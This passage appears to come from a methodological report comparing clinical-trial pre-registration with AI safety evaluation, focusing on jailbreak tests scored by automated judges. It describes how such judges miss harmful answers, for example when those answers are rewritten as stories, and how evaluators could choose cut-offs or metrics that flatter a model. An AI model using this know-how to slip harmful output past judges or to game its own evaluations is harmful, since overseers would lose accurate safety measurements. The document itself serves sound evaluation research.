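3. In the new trial, the analysts calculate each patient's predicted outcome, called a prognostic score, and adjust for that single number.

The model can be as complicated as the company likes. Demonstrations of PROCOVA on Alzheimer's disease used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a deep learning model. Because the model is built without the new trial's outcomes, a poor one makes the score less useful but does not affect the false-positive rate.

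The gain from adjusting for a prognostic score depends on the correlation r between the score and the outcome. Adjusting for the score leaves about 1 − r² of the original variance, and the number of patients needed shrinks in proportion. Suppose a patient's starting blood pressure has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and a prognostic score has a correlation of 0.6. Adjusting for blood pressure leaves 75% of the variance and adjusting for the score leaves 64%, so a trial that used the score instead of blood pressure would need about 15% fewer patients (0.64 / 0.75 ≈ 0.85). If the score's correlation in the new trial is only 0.5, it has no advantage over blood pressure, and a company that had planned a smaller trial would have enrolled too few people. The EMA therefore advises companies to measure the correlation on data they did not use to train the model.

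The agency limited its approval to continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, and to the linear models commonly used for them. It would not approve a standard way of building the prognostic model, because it could not foresee whether models would predict well in every disease. It also warned that data from past patients may no longer predict outcomes well when the available treatments change.

AI evaluators could use a similar approach by choosing a judge based on earlier models' answers and fixing that choice before they test the new model. This would protect them less than it protects a drug trial. In a trial, the company assigns treatments at random, so a weak prognostic score mostly makes the result less precise. But a judge that mislabels the new model's answers can bias the result, no matter how early the evaluators chose it.

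Some regulators' statisticians are more comfortable with such scores than others. Two speakers from drug regulators gave their personal views at an industry workshop in September 2023. In *Adjusting for covariates in randomized clinical trials for drugs and biological products*, Rubin (2023), an FDA statistician, said that a score from external studies keeps the analysis valid even if the machine learning behind it is a "black box". In *Covariate adjustment*, Brandt (2023), who works for Germany's drug regulator, was more hesitant. He saw possible benefits and little harm in using the scores in linear models. He advised against using them for now in methods such as logistic regression, because the effect being estimated then depends on a score that nobody can interpret. He also objected to proposals to keep the models confidential.

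Brandt's slides describe a case in which a company creates a black-box score and adjusts for it in the single trial that supports its application. With the score, the drug's effect is clinically relevant, with a p-value of 0.01. Without it, the effect is borderline, with a p-value of 0.08. The company argues that a bad score could only have hurt its chances. That argument works if the company had committed to the score before unblinding, but if it could have reported either analysis, it had two chances of success.

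### Newer signs from the regulators

The EMA's statistical experts met industry statisticians in June 2024. The agency took no official minutes, but notes by the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI), *Methodology Working Party (MWP) Interested Parties Meeting* (2024), record "skepticism about data adaptive methods". The experts preferred well-understood methods and discouraged complicated ones that "save very few patients". The modest gains in most of Balzer and colleagues' eight later trials give the experts' view some support.

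In September 2025, two statisticians from the drug company Bayer asked a panel of regulators what a company should do when nobody knows beforehand which covariates are strong, a situation the EMA had set aside ten years earlier (Ratitch and Farjat, 2025, *Acceptability of prognostic score covariate adjustment and Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation (TMLE)*). They offered two options. One is a prognostic score from past data, which needs a suitable historical dataset and loses efficiency if the new patients differ from the old ones. The other is TMLE, the method SEARCH used, with models fitted to the trial's own data. It avoids both problems but is more complex. EFPIA, the European drug industry federation, has also asked the EMA to update its guideline to cover methods such as TMLE.

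European regulators' statisticians discussed using covariates in trials with industry in May 2026, according to minutes from EFSPI (2026). They had seen only a few applications with synthetic covariates, which combine many measurements into one score, and not many that used machine learning. They called synthetic covariates "problematic" because nobody can interpret them, and worried that each company would propose its own. They also doubted that companies should use covariates to justify smaller trials, since a trial also needs enough patients to reveal side effects.

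The industry side asked why a score has to be interpretable if it is used only to improve precision. It added that companies can make a trial smaller in other ways, such as admitting a narrower group of patients or changing the outcome measure, but that these change what the trial is about. The industry side seems right, at least for estimators that keep the estimand fixed.

The written rules have barely changed. In its *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025), the EMA scheduled work to start in 2026 on a Q&A about synthetic covariates, to be read alongside the 2015 guideline. In the United States, Rubin was still presenting the 2023 recommendations at a June 2026 webinar in PSI's *Video-on-Demand Library* (2026). EFSPI's 2026 *Charter* for its work on covariates lists data-adaptive selection as an open question.

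### Whether trials report the outcomes they planned

All these rules depend on investigators following their plans and on someone noticing if they do not. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared each published report with the protocol from before the trial or, if there was none, with the registry entry. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change made after the trial began. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change.

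The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials, or 87%, and wrote to the journal about each one.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 11 | 0 |
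| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 141 of 218 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 450 of 818 | 58 | 23 |

Authors kept to their primary outcomes much better than to their secondary ones. Thirteen of the 67 trials omitted at least one planned primary outcome entirely. Authors also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, or about five per trial. Only 29 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began.

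These figures count departures from the plan, which may not have changed any conclusion. As evidence on whether they did, Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier audits. In the median audit, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight audits that covered the direction of the changes, switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials.

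### What the journals and authors replied

The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, but took an average of 150 days. According to Goldacre and colleagues, editors at the *New England Journal* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, while editors at *Annals* suggested that switching was acceptable if it did not affect the main results. Some editors seemed not to realise that CONSORT allows changes if authors declare them.

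Twenty teams of authors replied to the 23 published letters. In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. They were judging replies to their own criticism, so their conclusion warrants some caution, and at least two of the replies are worth considering.

Goldacre and colleagues found different lists of outcomes for PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, in the protocol and in two versions of the registry entry, all from 2015. The investigators answered that they had published their analysis plan before unblinding. European and American regulators would also treat unblinding as the deadline, since nobody can choose an outcome based on its result before then. But a team with several lists can decide later which one to call the plan, and the published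 report did not explain why the lists differed.

Another team had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years. COMPare counted each measurement at each time point as a separate outcome, so this one trial accounts for 21 of the 25 undeclared outcomes that it counted in the *BMJ*. The team said, with some justification, that this exaggerated the problem. Still, an investigator who can choose among several time points has several chances of a good result. This team had reported all of them, which removes most of that risk.

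COMPare published its coding sheets so that authors could challenge them. The team learned that it had recorded two of the 756 discrepancies wrongly. It also added two outcomes that were not in its own protocol, and declared both.

### Whether they run the analyses they planned

An investigator can report the planned outcome but change how they analyse it. Adaptive pre-specification is meant to control this freedom. In *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses*, Cro, Forbes and colleagues (2020) looked for such changes in trials that six leading general medical journals published between January and April 2018. They compared each publication with the public protocol or analysis plan and, as the title indicates, found unexplained departures.

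Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. A 2014 systematic review, *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials*, found three studies that compared analysis methods between documents. One found discrepancies in 3 of 42 trials and another in 7 of 8. These samples are too small to establish a general rate.

The same review covers the choice of which patients to analyse, which changes the question being asked. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone as originally assigned, whether or not they took the drug, while a per-protocol analysis keeps only the patients who followed the instructions. In one of the reviewed studies, 23 of 25 trials reported only one analysis, usually the per-protocol one. If patients stop taking a drug because it makes them ill, leaving them out can make the drug look better than it would be in practice. A developer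 could do something similar in a safety test by dropping the runs in which a model crashed or refused to answer.

### Registration without a detailed plan

Economists also register their experiments, and some add a pre-analysis plan, their equivalent of a statistical analysis plan. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. If many researchers do this, results that barely reach significance will be more common than results that barely miss it.

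An earlier version of Brodeur and Cook's paper, which covers trials published from 2018 through 2021, found much the same distribution of test statistics in registered and unregistered studies. Registered studies with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. The published version offers the explanation that many registrations have no plan, or one too vague to limit what researchers do once they have the data.

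Economists who write complete plans may also be more careful in other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that the plans made the difference. It is consistent with the warning from Kahan and colleagues about plans that lack detail. An AI developer that registered a safety test but left out the judge's instructions, the number of runs or the treatment of crashes could still try several versions of the analysis.

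## Choosing a cut-off or an outcome measure from the data

Investigators can lock a complete plan and follow it exactly, yet still use the data to choose what the study measures. SEARCH's rule chose among several ways of estimating one ratio, whereas a rule that picks a cut-off or an outcome measure chooses among different quantities. Cross-validation cannot show which of those quantities the reader wanted to know.

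### Cut-offs in diagnostic tests

Many blood tests return a number, and doctors need a cut-off above which they treat the patient as ill. The test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Raising the cut-off lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

Suppose the levels of a marker follow a bell curve with the same spread in ill and healthy people, and the average is 1.5 standard deviations higher in the ill. A cut-off halfway between the two averages flags 77% of the ill and clears 77% of the healthy. A cut-off that clears 95% of the healthy flags only 44% of the ill. The test's sensitivity depends on the cut-off, so nobody can state one without the other.

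Investigators who don't know which cut-off to use may try every possible one on their own patients and keep the best. A common criterion is the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Its true value is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. But the cut-off with the highest index in a sample ranks first partly by chance.

A marker that has nothing to do with the disease shows how much luck can contribute. Take 20 ill and 20 healthy people, and let J be the highest Youden index that any cut-off reaches among them. All orderings of the 40 people by marker level are equally likely, and counting them gives

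P(J ≥ k/20) = C(40, 20 − k) / C(40, 20),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average J works out at 0.17. With equal groups, the share of people classified correctly is (1 + J)/2, so this useless marker appears to be right about 59% of the time. It will be right for 50% of the next patients. With 100 people in each group the apparent figure falls to 54%, so small studies exaggerate the most.

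The search also produces false positives. Suppose the investigators call the marker useful if it classifies at least 26 of the 40 people correctly. A useless marker passes 5.6% of the time if they fix the cut-off in advance at the median of all 40 levels, 16.8% if they use the best cut-off (k = 6 in the formula), and 34% if they also decide afterwards whether high or low levels indicate disease.

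Some researchers instead divide patients into a high and a low group at each possible cut-off, test whether the groups differ, and keep the cut-off with the smallest p-value. In a large sample, trying only the three quartiles as cut-offs raises the type I error rate from 5% to about 12%, and trying more cut-offs raises it further.

### Fresh data correct the error rate

Splitting the data removes this bias, as it does when an evaluator picks a judge. A significance test on the second group of patients will then have its usual 5% error rate.

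This repair doesn't help a reader who needed a different cut-off. Suppose a hospital wants to screen the public and can tolerate false alarms in at most 5% of healthy people. Researchers studying the marker described above pick the cut-off with the highest Youden index on half their patients, and report a sensitivity of 77% from the other half. That figure is unbiased, but at the cut-off that meets the hospital's limit, the test detects only 44% of people who are ill.

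The Youden index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Whether that suits a particular hospital depends on how much a missed case and a false alarm would each harm its patients, which the study's data don't measure.

### When the data choose the quantity

Statisticians have worked out what such a procedure estimates. *Statistical Inference for Data Adaptive Target Parameters* (Hubbard, Kherad-Pajouh and van der Laan, 2016) studies estimands ("target parameters") that researchers define using the data. (Van der Laan also helped to develop the rule that SEARCH used.) The paper's main method has four steps.

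1. Divide the data into V equal parts, for example five.

2. Set one part aside and use the rest to choose a quantity and a way of estimating it.

3. Estimate the chosen quantity on the part set aside.

4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, and average the V estimates.

Let ψ_v be the true value, in the whole population, of the quantity chosen in round v. The procedure estimates

ψ = (ψ_1 + … + ψ_V) / V,

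and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

ψ̂ ± 1.96 × σ̂ / √n.

Here n is the number of observations, and σ̂² is the estimated variance of the influence curve, averaged over the V rounds. In large samples, under fairly weak conditions, this interval contains ψ 95% of the time.

The method lets analysts explore the data as they like, provided that in each round they ignore the part set aside. Hubbard and colleagues see advantages in specifying the search in advance but don't require it. Adaptive pre-specification, by contrast, needs a written rule because it uses the same data to choose an estimator and to calculate the result.

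The drawback is that ψ can be hard to interpret. Suppose the analysts use the method to choose a cut-off and report the test's sensitivity. In three of five rounds they pick a cut-off of 50 units and find sensitivities of 82%, 79% and 82%. In the other two they pick 60 units and find 68% and 64%. The average is 75%, but sensitivity is about 81% at 50 units and 66% at 60, so a doctor who uses either cut-off will not get 75%. The confidence interval around the 75% is valid for a mixture of the two tests, but nobody will use that mixture in practice.

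The analysts could instead use all the data both to choose one cut-off and to estimate its sensitivity. That gives a single quantity, which is easier to understand. However, Hubbard and colleagues show that the usual confidence interval then needs stronger assumptions, including limits on how flexible the search can be. They also note that their methods match the precision of an analysis fixed in advance only "relative to a different target".

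Sometimes people need the quantity that the data define. The paper's main example uses a study that followed 3,524 men from Californian companies for 8.5 years. The researchers wanted to know how much heart disease doctors could prevent by lowering cholesterol only in men who would benefit. Ideally, doctors would treat exactly those men whom treatment would save from heart disease, but nobody can observe the same man both with and without treatment. A more modest target is the effect of treating men whose true average risk, given their characteristics, would fall by more than a set amount, but estimating it requires very accurate estimates of those risks. The researchers therefore settled on the effect of the treatment rule they had learned from the data.

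That last quantity measures how well the learned rule works, not how well the best possible rule would work. A doctor who plans to use the learned rule wants this information, and so does a safety team that has built a filter and wants to know how much harmful text it will block. But it isn't what a regulator wants to know when asking how often a model gives dangerous answers, because the figure depends on whichever definition of "dangerous" was selected from the data.

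### Changing the question during a drug trial

Drug regulators let some trials choose their estimand from the data. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) sets out conditions for this. It is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. An adaptive design lets investigators change a trial based on the results so far, in ways they planned before it started. For example, they might begin with two doses of a drug and continue with the better one, or begin with all patients and later enrol only those with a certain genetic marker.

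The effect of a high dose is a different quantity from the effect of a low dose, so these designs change the question. The draft therefore calls for all candidate estimands to be "fully pre-specified and clinically relevant". If a numeric marker defines a group of patients, the company should justify any threshold at the planning stage.

The company also has to account for luck, which tends to make the chosen dose look more effective than it is. Suppose two doses each lower blood pressure by 5 points, and each interim estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The better-looking dose will appear to lower blood pressure by 6.1 points on average. Pooling the interim results with an equally large second stage reduces the exaggeration from 1.1 points to about 0.6. ICH notes that some exaggeration remains even if investigators select the dose on a different outcome that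 predicts the main one. It wants companies to measure this bias and prefers estimates that correct for it.

The draft discusses five common types of adaptation: stopping early, changing the sample size, selecting patients, selecting treatments, and changing the odds of receiving each treatment. It does not include selecting the endpoint, the outcome by which the trial judges the drug, though it does not forbid it. It describes the choice of endpoints as work for the earlier development program and lists it among the aims of exploratory trials, which are usually followed by a separate trial to confirm their findings. A company unsure which of two endpoints is better would normally be expected to find out before its confirmatory trial.

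ICH is more relaxed than SEARCH's investigators were about departures from the planned rule. It generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the people reviewing the interim results depart from that rule, because an unexpected side effect might make the "winning" dose a bad choice. An independent committee normally does this review and keeps the results from the company. An AI developer that tests its own model would need a similar separation before it could claim the same freedom.

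Another reason regulators can tolerate a changed estimand here is that they can change the approval to match it. If a trial narrows to patients with a genetic marker, they can approve the drug for only those patients. AI evaluators would find this harder to copy, because a developer whose model looks safe only when each user gets one attempt would have to limit users to one attempt after release.

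ICH endorsed the draft of E20 on 25 June 2025. Existing regional guidance, including the FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, remains valid until a final version replaces it. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) reports that ICH finalised a different guideline at its June 2026 assembly. ICH met again on 17 and 18 November. GMP Publishing's *ICH* news page lists a guideline on drug stability as final "among other things" after that meeting, so it is unconfirmed whether E20 is final.

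### One attempt or any of many

In an AI evaluation, the metric can change the question just as a cut-off does. Let p_i be the chance that harmful request i succeeds on a single attempt, and suppose attempts are independent. With N requests, the success rate on one attempt is

S_1 = (p_1 + … + p_N) / N.

The share of requests that succeed at least once in k attempts is

S_k = [(1 − (1 − p_1)^k) + … + (1 − (1 − p_N)^k)] / N.

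Compliance rates after one attempt and after fifty can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A always complies with 10% of the requests and never with the others, so its rate is 10% after either number of attempts. Model B has a 2% chance of complying on each attempt at any request, as in the earlier example, so its rate rises from 2% to 64%. Model A is worse if each user asks once, but model B is far worse if an attacker keeps trying. More data would not settle which model is safer, because that depends on which kind of user the evaluator is worried about.

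An evaluator who copied SEARCH's criterion and chose the metric with the smallest variance would make things worse. The variance of a share p measured on N requests is about p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks as p approaches zero. With 200 requests, the standard error would be 1.0 percentage points for model B's one-attempt rate and 3.4 points for its fifty-attempt rate. The evaluator would therefore choose the one-attempt rate and report 2%. In SEARCH, it was almost impossible to tell from the variance whether an estimate was welcome. In this evaluation, the metric with the lowest harm rate tends to have the smallest variance, so a developer who proposed the rule could predict that it would favour the reassuring answer.

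Once the evaluator has fixed the number of attempts, there is still room for a choice that affects only precision. Say the question is how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and the evaluator has made fifty attempts at each request. One estimator looks at the first ten and ignores the rest. Another averages over every possible set of ten: if c of the fifty succeeded, it gives the request a score of

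1 − C(50 − c, 10) / C(50, 10).

A request with one success in fifty attempts scores 20%. Both methods estimate S_10, and the second is more precise because it uses all the attempts.

Pooling all the requests and extrapolating from their overall success rate can give the wrong answer. For model A, this method gives 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, when the true figure is 10%, because it doesn't distinguish requests that always work from requests that never do. An evaluator should therefore leave it out of the candidate set, however small its variance.

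### Where "harmful" begins

Now suppose a judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 for how much it would help someone make a dangerous chemical. The table gives invented results for two models.

| An answer counts as harmful if it scores | What such an answer offers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | At least useful hints | 30% | 15% |
| 6 or more | At least part of a method | 12% | 9% |
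| 8 or more | A method someone could follow | 2% | 7% |

If the developer considers a model dangerous when more than 10% of its answers are harmful, model A fails at the first two cut-offs and passes at the third. Model B looks safer than model A at the first two and more dangerous at the third. Each row has a different estimand. Someone worried about skilled chemists might care about hints, since they could fill in the gaps, while someone worried about amateurs might care only about complete methods.

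Held-out data do not prevent this problem. A developer could use half of model A's answers to find that a cut-off of 8 gives the lowest harm rate, then confirm on the other half that only 2% of answers score at least 8. The 2% would be accurate, and the developer could truthfully report that it had chosen the cut-off on separate data. But it could have predicted this choice without any data, because answers that score at least 8 can never outnumber those that score at least 6. Choosing the cut-off with the smallest variance would give the same result whenever all the harm rates are below half.

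Evaluators who are unsure which definition is right can publish the whole table and state in advance which row will decide whether the model passes. They can do the same with success rates after one, ten and fifty attempts. Readers with a different concern can then look up the row that matters to them. If the evaluators don't name the deciding row in advance, publishing the other rows helps only readers who notice that the developer could have chosen a different one.

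### When the data can set the cut-off

Sometimes a cut-off has no meaning of its own and has to be found from the data. Suppose a developer wants an automated filter to block harmful answers but will accept blocking only 5% of harmless ones. The evaluation then measures what share of harmful answers the filter catches at that false-alarm rate. It doesn't matter whether the cut-off is 6.2 or 7.1. If a new version of the filter gave every answer one extra point, the right cut-off would rise by one point and the evaluation would still measure the same thing.

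The developer could score 1,000 harmless answers and set the cut-off at the fiftieth-highest score, blocking anything that scores at least that high. It would then measure, on separate answers, how many harmful ones the filter catches. The cut-off's true false-alarm rate would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across repeated samples of 1,000 harmless answers. With 100 answers and a cut-off at the fifth-highest score, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points. The confidence interval for the catch rate should include this variation, which the developer can estimate by repeating the calibration on many random resamples of the harmless answers.

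This kind of calibration provides information about the filter. It doesn't show how often the model itself gives harmful answers, because the filter flags some harmless answers and misses some harmful ones. An evaluator can also use data to choose a cut-off for estimating the model's rate of harmful answers if human labels have already defined "harmful", because the cut-off is then only part of the instrument for reproducing those labels.

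A developer can still influence a calibrated cut-off through its choice of harmless answers. Cake recipes will probably score very low, so a filter calibrated on them can have a low cut-off and catch many harmful answers. Answers to chemistry homework will score higher, which raises the cut-off and makes the same filter miss more. In both cases, the filter blocks 5% of the harmless answers used to calibrate it. The plan therefore has to state where those answers will come from and how the developer will sample them, as well as the 5% rate.

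## Automated judges in jailbreak tests

A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. To measure how well a model resists, evaluators take a list of harmful requests, apply an attack to each, and collect the model's answers. A judge then labels each answer, and the attack success rate is usually the share of requests for which the judge finds a harmful answer. If the judge makes mistakes, the rate can be wrong even if the evaluators have defined "harmful" well.

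### Why a language model does the scoring

Jailbreak tests can produce answers faster than people can label them. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran ten attacks on 25 models and collected more than five million answers. At one minute per answer, one person would need over 40 working years to label them.

Early studies used a keyword judge, a program that searched for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful jailbreak. This method takes little compute, but it counts rambling or useless answers as harmful. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword judge matched the majority vote of three experts on 62 of 100 answers, while the language model GPT-4 matched it on 92. The keyword judge wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless answers, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 5%.

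Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who built the PandaGuard testing system, compared judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.07 to 0.13 between a judge that looks for refusal phrases and three language models. The language models agreed with one another moderately well.

Some judges are general-purpose models with written instructions. Others are models trained for the task, such as the judge that comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests.

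### The Coin Flip audit

Developers of judges usually check them against human labels on a fixed set of answers, and report high agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines whether judges still work when the attack, the tested model or the topic changes. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods that ranged from simply asking to automated searches.

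People then scored answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted scores of 3 or more as harmful, even if the instructions in the answer would not have worked. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. These add up to 6,642, but the paper also gives a total of 6,442.

An automated judge called StrongREJECT had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but the human labellers found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. By their labels, nearly four in five of the flags were false alarms. The paper reverses the shares, printing 78% harmful and 22% harmless, which would make most of the flags look correct.

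The team tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench judge. It used 2,746 of the answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy is given as 57% in the text but 53% in a figure caption. When the team asked directly for harmful content, the HarmBench judge was right about 45% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy also varied by topic and between individual requests.

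A different threshold would not have helped much. On the Llama model's answers, JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, while guessing would give 50%. This measure does not depend on any threshold.

The researchers corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. If a judge reports success on 80% of requests but only a quarter of its flags are right, the corrected rate is 20%. In the paper's main example, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. That attack collects up to 10,000 answers per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers to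 the same request, so a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on most requests.

This correction can only lower a success rate, because people labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. Most of the others were refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. The study therefore cannot show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. If StrongREJECT missed many, the true success rate could be higher than the reported one.

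Leaving out the easy refusals also makes the judges look worse than they would on a full set. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are plain refusals that any judge would label harmless, and a judge is right about 55 of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but it does little better than chance on the answers that decide the success rate. This may explain much of the gap between the audit and earlier, more favourable studies. Differing definitions may also explain some of the disagreement, since the labellers counted partial compliance with caveats as harmful and a judge with a stricter definition of harm would not.

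The researchers suggest testing models on requests that are easier to judge. Keeping only the 41 easiest of the 100 requests raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. But the researchers chose those 41 using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so part of the gain is probably luck. A success rate on those 41 requests also measures something different from a rate on all 100.

### Harmful answers that judges miss

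Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, directly measured how many harmful answers judges miss. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers and had a language model rewrite them in three styles without changing their meaning. New human labels matched the original ones almost perfectly. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful answers each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
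|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The HarmBench judge missed 12% of harmful answers in their original form and 36% after they were rewritten as stories. A model could therefore look safer just because it writes in a more literary style.

A judge can miss every harmful answer and still appear reliable. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) asked eight general-purpose models to label the same answers, using the same instructions, as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The next table shows the share that each judge labelled as compliance, out of 900 answers from each of two tested models.

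| Judge | Answers from Qwen2.5-7B | Answers from Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of Gemma's answers as compliant, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's reference judge, on 78% of them. Most of the answers were refusals, so a judge that labelled everything a refusal would have agreed on 72%. The small judges mostly mislabelled compliant answers as "evasion", especially when the answers were written as fiction or history. Bin Safi recommends publishing each judge's count for every label, which takes no extra work and would have shown Llama's count of zero for compliance.

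The reference judge was probably too lenient as well. Volunteers labelled 89 of Gemma's answers, and their labels, weighted to represent all 900, gave a compliance rate of 28%. Gemini's figure for the same sample was 15%.

### Errors that differ between models

A judge with the same error rates on every model would usually still rank the models correctly. Let α be the true success rate on a single attempt, t the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags. The expected reported rate is

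tα + f(1 − α).

A comparison between two models can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which each model gives harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%.

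Beyer and colleagues found that an automated judge had probably distorted a 2024 OpenAI paper's comparison of its model o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to the judge, o1 resisted about 87.5% of the attacks and Claude about 79% (p = 0.004). According to human labels in the paper's appendix, the figures were 92% and 90% (p = 0.38). The judge had understated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by less than 5. Beyer and colleagues still consider the paper's overall findings sound because OpenAI also used larger internal tests.

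One study had no human labels for its five million answers, but it compared the success rates from the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges. The gap reached 24% for some models and 25% for some attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports a gap of about 30% between two newer judges on models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

A judge's errors don't always change a conclusion. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a person labelled 250 answers from four experimental conditions, with extra answers from near the judge's threshold. The judge agreed with only 80% of these labels. Switching to human labels would have changed the success rates by −3 to +7 percentage points, without reversing any of the main comparisons. Checking the comparisons against human labels is more useful than measuring average accuracy, because it tests whether the judge's mistakes affect the researchers' comparison.

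### Studies in which judges do well

Several recent studies support automated judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of one set and 95% of the other, and wrongly marked 6% and 4% of failed attacks as successful. A version of StrongREJECT that uses written instructions agreed with the labels on 90% and 93%. The Coin Flip team had used a different version, a small model trained for the task, so a plan that names only "StrongREJECT" does not specify which judge will be used.

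Mu's judges mostly ran on a 2026 language model, but the answers they judged came from older models such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so the results don't show how well they would judge a new model's answers. One of the two sets also came from the team that created JADES, although JADES did best on the other set too.

Judges have also done well in specialised areas. In *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a judge agreed with a panel of finance-trained people on about 94% of answers to requests for help with financial wrongdoing. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 between a judge and human labellers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. However, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence.

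### Choosing a judge for a new model

A judge's accuracy also depends on the answers it scores. The HarmBench judge agreed with people on 88% of the answers in one of Mu's sets, 83% of Eiras and colleagues' original answers, 75% of the story versions, and about half of the answers in parts of the Coin Flip audit. An evaluator who chooses a judge by its published accuracy is relying on a figure measured on someone else's mix of models, attacks and refusals.

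Suppose an evaluator pre-registers a rule to use the judge that misses the fewest harmful answers. On Eiras and colleagues' original answers, that judge would be WildGuard, which missed one, while Llama Guard 3 missed two. On the stories, WildGuard missed six and Llama Guard 3 missed one. If the originals came from past models and a new model wrote in the style of the stories, the evaluator would pick the wrong judge despite following the rule exactly and using held-out data. The held-out answers therefore have to come from the model under test and from the same attacks as the evaluation.

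*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) comes close to choosing its scoring method from held-out data. It compared four judges with human labels on answers from its own experiments, with and without defences in place. The HarmBench judge was the most accurate in both settings, at 82% and 90%, so the paper adopted it. Because the paper used the same labels to choose the judge and to measure its accuracy, both figures are probably a little too high.

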